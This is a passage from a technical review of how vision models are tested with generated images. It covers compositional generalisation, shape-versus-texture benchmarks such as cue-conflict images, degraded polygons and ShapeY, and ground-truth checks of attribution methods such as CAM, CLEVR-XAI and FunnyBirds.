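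Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested disentanglement as a remedy in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), using variational autoencoders that separated the factors to different degrees. According to the group's follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), the highly disentangled models succeeded when a single combination of all factors was missing from training, but failed when every combination of certain values of some factors was missing. The result was the same when the researchers gave perfectly separated factors directly to the half of the model that draws the image. They concluded that disentanglement makes models easier to interpret and can reduce the data they need, but is not enough for harder kinds of generalization. The follow-up also cites a study of 17 learning approaches by Schott and colleagues as evidence against the remedy.

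Camposampiero and colleagues provide indirect evidence in favour of disentanglement. They compared ordinary networks with designs that have a separate subnetwork for each factor. These designs were about 21 percentage points more accurate on average than ConvNeXt, the best ordinary network, but a ResNet-18 built this way had 300% to 600% more parameters than an ordinary one. A ResNet-18 that separated only the first layer and the final classifiers, and shared everything between them, had 6.4% to 16% more parameters than an ordinary one and was 23.43 percentage points more accurate on average. These networks learned from labels for every factor, which the autoencoders did not have. The evidence is indirect because the designs process the factors separately but do not guarantee that the resulting representation is disentangled.

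In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to answer questions about rendered scenes. One of their three rendered worlds, in the style of the CLEVRTex dataset, has 192 kinds of object, each a combination of shape, size and material. They held out 20% of the kinds for testing and trained on scenes made from 80%, 40% or 20% of the kinds. One transformer received the true properties of every object instead of an image. On questions about the held-out kinds, it was almost 100% accurate after training on 80% of the kinds, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. Even when the input lists each property separately, the network has to learn to use each one independently of the others, and it learns this poorly from a small set of combinations.

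Kapl and colleagues also compared DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, with DINOSAURv2, which compresses DINOv2's output into seven slots. The table shows their accuracy (%) on held-out kinds of object in the CLEVRTex world when a small or a larger transformer answers the questions.

| Kinds of object in training | DINOv2, small | DINOSAURv2, small | DINOv2, larger | DINOSAURv2, larger |
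|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most with the small transformer, and the differences were much smaller in the other two worlds. Slots separate objects from one another but don't separate the properties of a single object, so these gains don't settle the dispute about disentanglement. The variety of training objects mattered more than the choice of representation. With the training set fixed at 40,000 images, accuracy fell steeply as the number of kinds of object shrank. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images drawn from 80% of the kinds as with 40,000 images drawn from 40%.

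Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the opposite end. They assume that a model succeeds on new combinations and work out what its representation must then look like. They consider linear classifiers, which read each factor from a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. If such classifiers get every combination right, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations they train on, the representation z must be a sum with one part for each factor:

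z = u(shape) + u(size) + u(rotation) + …

Changes in different factors must also move z in perpendicular directions. For dSprites, 113 vectors (3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32) would then describe all 737,280 images. The proof covers factors with two values and a standard training method that ends up placing the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Because the probabilities must not depend on the subset, every training example has to be the same distance from the boundary. Changing one factor therefore always shifts z by the same amount in the same direction. Under these conditions, a representation of this form is also sufficient.

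Such a sum explains only part of the variation in pretrained networks' representations. Uselis and colleagues measured the share it explains, where 1 would be a perfect fit. On coloured dSprites images, the PUG animals and a third set, the networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Networks with a better fit were more accurate on all three sets. This is only a correlation, and stronger networks may be better on both measures. Linear classifiers also favour representations with a linear structure.

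The two sides partly measure different abilities. Uselis and colleagues test whether a simple classifier can read a factor from the representation of a new combination. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested whether a network can draw the new combination, and found that separated factors were not enough. FgSeg redrew new combinations well although classifiers could not reliably read the shape from its representation, so one ability evidently doesn't guarantee the other. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the link between disentanglement and compositional generalization unclear.

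### What counts as new

Whether a combination is new depends on the factors the experimenter has chosen. In the pentomino set, a W can be described as a new value of "shape" or as a new combination of familiar corners. The choice of factors also affects how hard the test is. Kapl and colleagues found that models trained on the usual shares of possible objects in Super-CLEVR, one of their worlds, did as well on held-out objects as on familiar ones, so they had to cut the training objects to 10%, 5% and 1% of the possible ones. They suspect that many of Super-CLEVR's factors hardly matter for the questions, so an object could be new in ways that didn't affect the answer. A list of factor values for one object also doesn't cover binding, which is how a model attaches each colour to the right object in a scene with several.

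Pretraining makes it harder to ensure that a combination is new to a model. A model trained from random weights on generated images has seen only the combinations in its training set. CLIP's training images must include plenty of blue squares, so leaving blue squares out of later training on generated images doesn't make them new to the model. DINOv2 had also learned from a large image collection before Kapl and colleagues tested it. In reviewing earlier work, they note that accuracy on new combinations depends on how often the concepts occurred in pretraining and how varied the data were. Uselis and colleagues give the example that photographs often show a cat on a person but rarely a person on a cat.

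If a pretrained model succeeds on a held-out combination, it may have combined properties it had learned separately, or it may have already learned the combination during pretraining. A failure is easier to interpret, because earlier exposure should only have helped. Yet in experiments by Camposampiero and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs generally did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch. To ensure that a combination is new, testers can train a network from random weights or invent shapes that no earlier image contains. Training from random weights ensures this only for the network being trained, not for the pretrained models that people use.

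## Telling shape from texture and other cues

As with the cow on grass, a classifier could label a photograph of a cat correctly from the outline, the fur or the sofa. To find out whether it uses shape, texture or background, researchers have to make these cues conflict or remove some of them.

### Cat outlines with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

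To make such images, they took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles, in 16 categories. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then merged pairs by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one photograph and its surface statistics match another. These statistics record which small visual features tend to occur together, regardless of position. The resulting 1,280 "cue-conflict" images are altered photographs, so no drawing rule guarantees that both the shape and the texture survive the merging.

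People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of the 16 categories. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Suppose a network names the shape in 30 of 100 images, the texture in 50 and something else in 20. Its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%, because the formula excludes the other 20 answers. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four convolutional networks, all published between 2012 and 2015, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

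The training images were largely responsible for the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a variant of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the correct category for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes.

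The original percentages are out of date. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies found less texture bias in vision transformers, and that networks trained on images paired with text use shape in a more human-like way. But researchers still use the cue-conflict images to compare new models, so flaws in the test still matter.

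### Flaws in the ratio and in the images

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A model's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

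Measured shape bias also depends on which answers a network is allowed to give. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 categories, but the usual scoring considers only the categories in the test. With all 1,000 available, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Using these averages, the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

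Many of the images are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, judged the images more favourably because at least one of their 19 VLMs named the shape or the texture in all but 6 of the 1,200 images. But this doesn't show that both are recognisable.

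Style transfer also spreads the texture across the background, which gives it more of the picture than the shape has. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found that every model's shape bias rose as they made the background texture less conspicuous. In tests of 86 models, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found that removing the background texture raised shape bias about as much as training on repainted images did. The extra texture can't explain the whole gap between people and networks, since people chose the shape even with the background covered. (Burgert and colleagues suspect that the answer buttons, which showed silhouettes, encouraged them to.)

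Kim and colleagues propose measuring shape recognition and texture recognition separately, so that a model can do well on both or badly on both. Their replacement dataset has 6,000 images, with ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A model gets 1 point if the correct category is its top answer, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on through all 1,000 categories.

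### Whether cue conflicts matter outside the laboratory

Shape and texture usually indicate the same class in photographs, so a classifier rarely has to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may follow texture when the two conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet depend on other cues in ordinary photographs.

Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photographs and suppressed one cue at a time. They weakened texture by smoothing away fine detail while preserving edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid scrambles the overall outline but leaves many parts intact, while a 6-by-6 grid breaks up the parts as well. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after the smoothing, 83% after the coarse shuffle and only 28% after the fine one. People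 kept 76% after the fine shuffle. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

But the fine shuffle was a stronger intervention than the smoothing. By the paper's own measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape, while smoothing left about half of the texture. Some of the larger drop in accuracy may therefore reflect how much the shuffle removed. The comparison between people and networks avoids this problem because both saw the same shuffled images. It also shows how much the training method matters, since a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy.

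One defence of conflict tests is that some conflicts between shape and texture occur in everyday life. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) mentions a snakeskin shoe, which a classifier should not label as a snake. Another is that the original result doesn't depend on the odd look of style-transfer images. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) rendered eight 3D objects with seven animal skins in place of their usual surfaces. ResNet-18 failed on 90 to 95% of the images that it had classified correctly with the original surface, and its answers matched the skin more often than the object. The skins covered only the objects, so background texture can't have caused this.

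The experiment answers the objection that such images are unrealistic better than the objection that objects like a zebra-striped teapot are rare. Unnatural images can show what a network does when cues conflict, but not how often such conflicts will affect its answers in practice.

Leclerc and colleagues also rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. ResNet-18 recognized it best against skies, fields and mountains and worst in city and indoor scenes, even though mugs are usually found indoors. Accuracy fell as the background became busier, so for this mug, clutter seems to have mattered more than whether the setting was usual for a mug.

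### Polygons with missing edges or corners

Generated drawings can omit texture and surroundings to test a model on outlines alone. The Automated Shape Recoverability Test, a generator from Tang and Ley's *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (2023), draws a regular polygon and erases part of its outline. The model then has to name the polygon.

The program picks a circle of random size and position in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, spaces N points equally around it and joins them with black lines two pixels thick. It also rotates the polygon by a random angle. To erase a share p of the outline, it paints N white discs, either over the corners or over the middles of the sides. If P is the length of the whole outline, each disc has the radius

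r = pP / 2N

For example, a pentagon with 60-pixel sides has a perimeter P of 300 pixels. To erase half of it, each disc needs a radius of 0.5 × 300 / 10 = 15 pixels. A disc in the middle of a side removes 30 pixels and leaves the corners as small V shapes. A disc on a corner removes 15 pixels from each adjoining side, leaving a straight 30-pixel bar in the middle of every side. Both versions lose the same amount of line, so a difference in accuracy must come from where the gaps are.

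The full set has 1,260,000 images, with nine levels of damage from 10% to 70%. Tang and Ley say there are seven categories but name only six, from triangles to octagons. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses small fully connected networks to combine information across image patches. All four had already been trained on ImageNet photographs. After Tang and Ley fine-tuned them on undamaged polygons, the models classified undamaged polygons with over 99.7% accuracy.

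Tang and Ley also tested ResNets pretrained on fractals, which are intricate patterns drawn from formulas. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy (%) with each kind of pretraining, averaged here over the six named shapes. Guessing would give about 17%.

| Share of outline erased | Photographs, sides erased | Photographs, corners erased | Fractals, sides erased | Fractals, corners erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
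| 30% | 60.2 | 91.3 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| 40% | 37.1 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 83.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 72.1 |
| 60% | 22.1 | 19.4 | 21.7 | 90.8 |
| 70% | 17.6 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 71.3 |

With few exceptions, gaps in the sides hurt performance more than missing corners did. Both ResNets and MLP-Mixer showed this pattern, but the vision transformer did about equally well with either kind of damage. Tang and Ley infer that most of the networks rely mainly on edges, whereas people rely on corners.

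Accuracy differed widely between shapes. With half of the outline erased from the sides, the photograph-trained ResNet-18 got 92.9% of octagons right but hardly any pentagons, hexagons or heptagons. Tang and Ley found that as the damage increased, the networks tended to give the same answer for every shape, so a high score on one shape may only mean that it was the default answer. When the gaps were at the corners, the fractal-trained network did better with 60% of the outline missing than with 30%. It labelled almost no octagons correctly at 30% but 84% at 60%.

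The results for people come from experiments that the psychologist Irving Biederman published in 1987. He erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines in sketches of 18 objects and showed the sketches for a fraction of a second. People made more errors when the corners were missing. But the corners in a sketch of a real object show how its parts join. A regular polygon has no parts, and a viewer can find its missing corners by extending the sides until they meet. Tang and Ley acknowledge that the two tasks differ. Their results show that networks trained on whole outlines can fail badly on broken ones, but comparing the networks with people would require testing people on the same polygons.

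### Shapes hidden in scenes

In the *IllusionBench* dataset from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) arranged the houses, trees or waves of a scene to form the shape of an animal, an object or a logo, so the shape has no outline of its own. They generated each image from a black-and-white shape and a description such as "medieval village", using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, and ControlNet, an add-on that makes the layout follow a guide picture.

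Each of the three sets combines every shape with 11 kinds of scene. One has 6,864 images based on 48 shapes in 16 categories, mostly those of the cue-conflict test. Another has 5,577 images based on 39 logos of 21 brands. The largest has 20,064 images based on 456 emojis, which the model must sort into six broad classes such as "animal".

Because a model generated these images, a shape may not appear. Hemmat and colleagues therefore asked 60 people to label samples from the three sets, and their accuracy was between 95.6% and 97.2%. This shows that the shapes are visible, but Hemmat and colleagues warn that comparing this accuracy with the models' would be unfair, because the annotators were given instructions and worked examples.

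The main measure is shape recall, the share of images for which the model's answer includes the name of the shape. Scene recall is the same measure for the scene. An answer that names both counts toward both measures, whereas in the shape bias formula an answer can count toward only one of S and T. Hemmat and colleagues tested VLMs including GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and several versions of LLaVA, using only shapes that the model could already name from the plain black-and-white picture. Most models had a shape recall between 10% and 30%, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. GPT-4o had higher shape recall than the open-weight models on all three sets. On the emojis, guessing among six classes would give about 17%, so scores in the lower part of the 10% to 30% range show little or no ability to recognize the shape.

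The models could name the same shapes when nothing else was in the picture, so their failures did not come from lacking the word or the concept. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt made no consistent difference. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current VLMs perform.

### Matching views of the same object

*ShapeY* tests whether a network's internal representation places two views of an object close together, even when the object has turned, and requires no category names. Nam and colleagues used Blender to render 200 objects, ten in each of 20 categories, in plain grey on a black background. Without colour or texture, nearly all the information about the object comes from its shape and shading.

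The generator changes the view in five ways. It can tip the object forwards or backwards (pitch), turn it left or right (yaw), rotate it within the picture (roll), or shift it horizontally or vertically. These changes can occur alone or together, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. For each combination, the generator renders a sequence of 11 images with a standard view in the middle and rotations in steps of 9 degrees. Each object therefore has 31 × 11 = 341 views, for a total of 68,200 images.

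The network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the test measures how similar two lists a and b are by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For each image in turn, the program finds the most similar other image. The match is correct if it shows the same object. Without further rules this would be far too easy, because the set contains another view of the object turned by only 9 degrees. ShapeY therefore excludes views that are too close to the reference image. For a test of pitch and yaw together, with an exclusion radius of 2, the procedure is:

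1. Take the sixth image in a chair's pitch-and-yaw series as the reference.
2. Among the other views of this chair, allow only those from series in which both pitch and yaw change. There are eight such series, with 88 images.
3. Remove every image within two steps of position six, which means positions 4 to 8 in each series. Positions 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 remain, so 48 views of the chair are left.
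4. Keep all 67,859 images of the other 199 objects.
5. Count the match as correct only if the most similar image is one of the 48.

The closest permitted view of the chair differs from the reference by three steps, or 27 degrees, in both pitch and yaw, but other chairs may appear in the reference pose. To pass, a network must rate the same chair at a new angle as more similar to the reference image than a different chair at the reference angle. Picking an image at random would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. A larger radius makes the test harder, so the error rate at each radius shows how much rotation the representation tolerates.

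With the same radius but with pitch and roll combined, a standard ResNet-50 matched the correct object 53% of the time. Of the 321 pretrained networks in the study, DINOv2 did best, with 62%. A more lenient score accepts any object from the right category and applies the exclusion to all ten objects in that category. ResNet-50 reached about 81% on this score, so many of its errors came from confusing similar objects. But even DINOv2 sometimes matched objects of completely different shapes. Nam and colleagues write that people would never make such errors, though they didn't test any people.

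Changing the background caused further errors. In one version of the test, the correct matches included the identical view of the object on a light background, yet ResNet-50 still chose a different object nearly 60% of the time. Shape alone was enough to find a match, so ResNet-50's representation must depend heavily on other properties of the image.

Nam and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ResNet-50's unaltered representation, and it identified the category with 86% accuracy and the individual object with 79%. Unfamiliarity with grey objects therefore doesn't explain the low scores. The representation contains the information needed to tell the objects apart, but similarity within it doesn't follow shape closely. ShapeY requires the views of an object to lie closer to one another than to anything else, whereas classification only requires them to lie on the correct side of a boundary.

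Fine-tuning on half of the objects in each category raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 81% on those objects and to 70% on the others. But the fine-tuned network failed almost completely when the correct matches had a light background and the wrong ones had a black background. It had learned to handle rotation in these particular pictures but had become more sensitive to the background.

### How the abilities come apart

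Preferring shape in a conflict, recovering a damaged outline and grouping views by shape are different abilities. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary version, but it scored 27% on ShapeY, where the ordinary version scored 53%. Removing texture as a useful cue changed which cue the network followed in a conflict but did not help it recognise an object from another angle. Nam and colleagues conclude that shape involves more than contours.

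Doshi and colleagues found a similar split in another ability, recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts. They used a diffusion model to make 72 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces might show a wolf, and in another an elephant. Both pictures contain the same local textures, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. A network gets a point only if it names both animals correctly, and with nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair out of 81.

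Across the 86 models, the jigsaw score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted photographs raised shape bias substantially but left the jigsaw score almost unchanged. Accuracy on photographs was also a poor predictor of the jigsaw score. SigLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels classified ImageNet photographs with similar accuracy (74.96% and 76.35%). On the jigsaw pairs, SigLIP scored 77.78% and the ImageNet-trained model 23.61%.

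## Checking explanation methods against a known answer

Most of the tests so far change an image and compare the model's answers. An attribution map promises similar information from a single image. It is a picture that scores each region by its supposed influence on the model's output, often with bright colours for high scores. If a classifier labels a photograph "cow" and the map is bright on the grass, the classifier has apparently used the grass. (Other methods examine or alter a model's internal activity.)

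Explanation maps for photographs are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the model used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images can classify them by the cross alone. If it does, an accurate map will highlight the cross, and a doctor expecting it to highlight the tumour will think the map is wrong.

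One common test compares maps with the regions that people consider relevant. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains eight sets of photographs and medical images for this test. Radiologists marked the nodules in one set of lung scans, while in the pet photographs the outline of the whole animal is used in place of a human explanation. Zhang and colleagues call a match with such regions "alignment" and measure faithfulness to the model separately, since a map can have one without the other. Some alignment tests are very lenient. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and Arras, Osman and Samek note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) that always choosing the centre of the image does well.

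Tests of an explanation's faithfulness usually alter pixels and measure how the model's output changes. Average Drop, for example, darkens the regions that an explanation map scores low and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A map that gives every pixel the top score leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect result without showing which pixels matter. Altered photographs may also look unlike anything in the training data, which alone could lower the model's confidence.

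A generator can draw images in which only some regions carry information about the label. Researchers then know which regions a correct explanation map should highlight, or at least which ones it should not.

### Class activation maps on busy backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues tested this idea mainly on class activation mapping (CAM), which builds a map from the activity in one layer of a network. Each channel of a convolutional layer is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature occurs at each position. To explain a class, the method gives every channel k a weight wₖ, adds up the weighted grids Aₖ and replaces negative totals with zero:

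L = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Suppose the class is "triangle", and a channel that responds to sharp corners has a weight of 0.8, while one that responds to curves has a weight of −0.5. A position with a corner activity of 1 and a curve activity of 0 gets a score of 0.8. A position with a corner activity of 0.2 and a curve activity of 1 gets 0.16 − 0.5 = −0.34, which becomes 0. The program then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image.

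Versions of CAM differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with the channel's activity, averaged over all positions. Most versions use the last convolutional layer, where the grid may be only 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Earlier layers have finer grids but produce noisier maps.

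Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or hollow, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The colour, rotation, size and position of the shape vary at random, and some shapes are very small. These six classes share the same range of backgrounds, and the test images use scenes that never appeared in training. Domeniconi and colleagues trained four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny), which all reached about 99% accuracy.

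The generator also records a mask of the pixels that belong to the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues treat this mask as the correct explanation map and score each method's map by its cosine similarity to the mask. ShapeY uses the same measure to compare views.

If a map is uniformly bright in one region and dark elsewhere, its similarity equals the area where the region and the shape overlap, divided by the square root of the product of the region's area and the shape's area. A map that covers exactly the shape scores 1. One that covers the shape and an equal area of background scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the shape fills 1% of the image, a map that is equally bright everywhere scores 0.1.

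Domeniconi and colleagues applied ten explanation methods. Five were versions of CAM, which they computed from an early layer of each network. The other five included Integrated Gradients, LIME and DeepLift. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients for each pixel as the image fades in from a blank one. LIME hides different sets of regions in the image and fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs. DeepLift compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a reference image.

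### Using the shapes to test the metrics

The main purpose of the experiment was to find out which of the metrics used on photographs can be trusted. Domeniconi and colleagues calculated how closely each metric's scores correlated with the cosine similarities. The widely used Average Drop had the lowest correlation, and ARCC, a metric they propose themselves, had the highest.

ARCC is the harmonic mean of three scores, ROAD, coherency and 1 − complexity, so a low value for any of them lowers the result considerably. ROAD removes the pixels the map ranks as most important first in one run and the least important first in another, filling the gaps with a blend of the surrounding pixels. If the map is good, the network's confidence falls much faster in the first run. Coherency measures whether the method produces a similar map when the image is masked with the first map. Complexity measures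 how much of the map is bright.

An older metric, ADCC, has the same form but uses 1 − Average Drop instead of ROAD. As a result, a map that gives nearly every pixel a score of 0.5 can get an undeservedly high score. Masking with this map only dims the image, so the model's confidence may hardly fall, and coherency is 1 because the method always produces the same map. With a complexity of 0.5, ADCC could reach 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, such maps scored about as well as real ones on ADCC but poorly on ROAD and ARCC.

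ARCC's lead over ROAD is less certain. ARCC's complexity term gives compact maps higher scores, which may particularly help it when the correct region is a small shape. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of rendered birds with a different scoring system, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again came last.

### Whether the mask is the correct map

The argument for the mask rests on the background being unrelated to the class. The generator ensures that the choice of scene is unrelated to the class, but some background pixels still carry information about it. An edge is visible only by contrast with the pixels just outside it, and a hollow circle differs from a filled one because the scene shows through the middle. A mask that ended at the drawn line would therefore leave out pixels needed for classification.

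The 99% accuracy is far above chance, which is strong evidence that the networks use the shape, but the background could still have some influence. A round face in the crowd might slightly raise the score for "circle" without changing the answer, and a faithful map should show this effect. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore go too far in calling any attribution to the background an error.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a network uses the whole shape. One corner is usually enough to distinguish a triangle from a square, a short piece of curve identifies a circle, and the area beside the edge shows whether the shape is filled. Suppose a network uses only one corner, covering a quarter of a square, and a map highlights exactly that corner. The map is perfectly accurate, but its cosine similarity with the mask of the whole square is only √(1/4) = 0.5. A map that covers the whole square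 and an equal area of background is less accurate but scores 0.71.

The score is therefore biased towards methods that fill in whole objects, unless the networks use whole objects. One could test whether they do by erasing parts of the shapes, as Tang and Ley did with their polygons, and checking whether the networks' answers change.

### Making the map choose between regions

Another weakness of images with one shape is that a method that highlights whatever stands out will do well, even if its maps have nothing to do with the network's decision. In CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues address this by using CLEVR's scenes, which contain several objects, with questions that specify which object matters. If the question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is that sphere. Another question about the same image can have a different correct region, so a method cannot succeed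 by highlighting every object.

The set has 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, all about the same 10,000 images. Complex questions have no single correct region, so Arras and colleagues built several masks from the steps of the program that answers each question. For the question "How many other objects are the same size as the shiny sphere?", the narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds the objects of the same size, and the widest also includes every shiny object that the program selected before narrowing to the sphere.

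Arras and colleagues use two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. A map that puts all its weight on a quarter of the sphere has a mass accuracy of 1, so this measure does not penalize a map when the network uses only part of an object. The same map would have a rank accuracy of little more than 0.25 if the remaining pixels, which all score zero, were ranked in random order.

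The question still doesn't determine which objects the network uses. In the earlier CLEVR example with two brown cubes, a network could answer without finding the cylinder, but the mask would include it.

*Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations* (Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) tests a network on images that are generated by cellular automata and contain no objects. A cellular automaton starts with a random row of black and white pixels and computes each new row from the one above. In the simplest kind, a pixel depends on the one directly above it and that pixel's two neighbours. These three pixels can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The network has to distinguish images that follow a rule from copies with shuffled pixels. Each copy has the same number of black pixels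 as its original, so only their arrangement differs.

To test attribution methods, Lei and colleagues divided each image into quadrants, leaving one intact, partially shuffling two and completely scrambling the fourth. The networks still classified the images with nearly 100% accuracy, so the intact quadrant should get the highest score and the scrambled one the lowest. When each treatment stayed in the same corner, all the gradient-based methods they tested on VGG19 passed this test except deconvolution, which sends only positive signals back through the network. Several methods gave the intact quadrant about five times the score of the scrambled one. On fully retrained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet18, only two methods passed. Results were generally worse when the treatments changed places from image to image.

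LIME and two other methods that alter parts of the image also failed. One of them, occlusion, hid only patches of 3 by 1 pixels. The rule repeats throughout the intact quadrant, so hiding one small patch leaves the network plenty of evidence. Occlusion may therefore have failed more because of the patch size than because of the general approach.

In another experiment, Lei and colleagues shuffled everything outside a central square. For the simplest rules, GoogLeNet's accuracy hardly fell until the square had almost disappeared. They also drew the left and right parts of some images with different rules, and accuracy depended mostly on the easier rule, even where it filled only a fifth of the image. These results support the worry about corners, because a network can classify images almost perfectly from a small region and tends to learn whichever evidence is easiest.

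### Removing parts

A mask can separate an object's distinguishing features from the rest of it. For *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) drew nine types of simple cells, plus a class of empty images. Three of the types are rectangular and differ only in border colour, so the mask assigns 0.9 to the border and 0.4 to the inside. This is more precise than a mask of the whole cell, but Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that people may disagree about which features distinguish the classes. The mask also marks what a network could use, but a network may need only part of the border.

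*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) finds out which features a network uses by removing them and measuring the effect. Its generator renders 50 species of cartoonish bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. It can render the same scene without the beak, without leaving a blank patch in its place. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network. The network learns to treat every species that fits an incomplete bird's remaining parts as equally likely.

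A part's measured importance is how far the species' score falls when the part is removed. Hesse and colleagues add up the map's values within each part and calculate the rank correlation ρ between these sums and the measured importances. The reported score is (1 + ρ)/2, so 1 means the same order, 0.5 no correlation and 0 the reverse order. If removal ranks the parts as beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet, and the map only swaps the beak and the wings, then ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

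FunnyBirds also allows for several correct explanations. The generator has the full list of species, so it can compute which sets of parts are enough to identify each one. If no other species has the same beak and tail, a network can ignore the wings. One test therefore gives full marks to a map that highlights any sufficient set, and another lowers the score if the map also highlights parts that make little difference when removed. This largely solves the corner problem at the level of parts, although a network may still use only the tip of a beak.

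Removing one part at a time can underestimate a part's importance when other parts provide the same information. If the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet, removing the beak may barely change the network's output. The beak will then seem unimportant even if the network uses it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the network treats each part separately, which need not be true. Training on incomplete birds may also teach a network to use more parts than it otherwise would.

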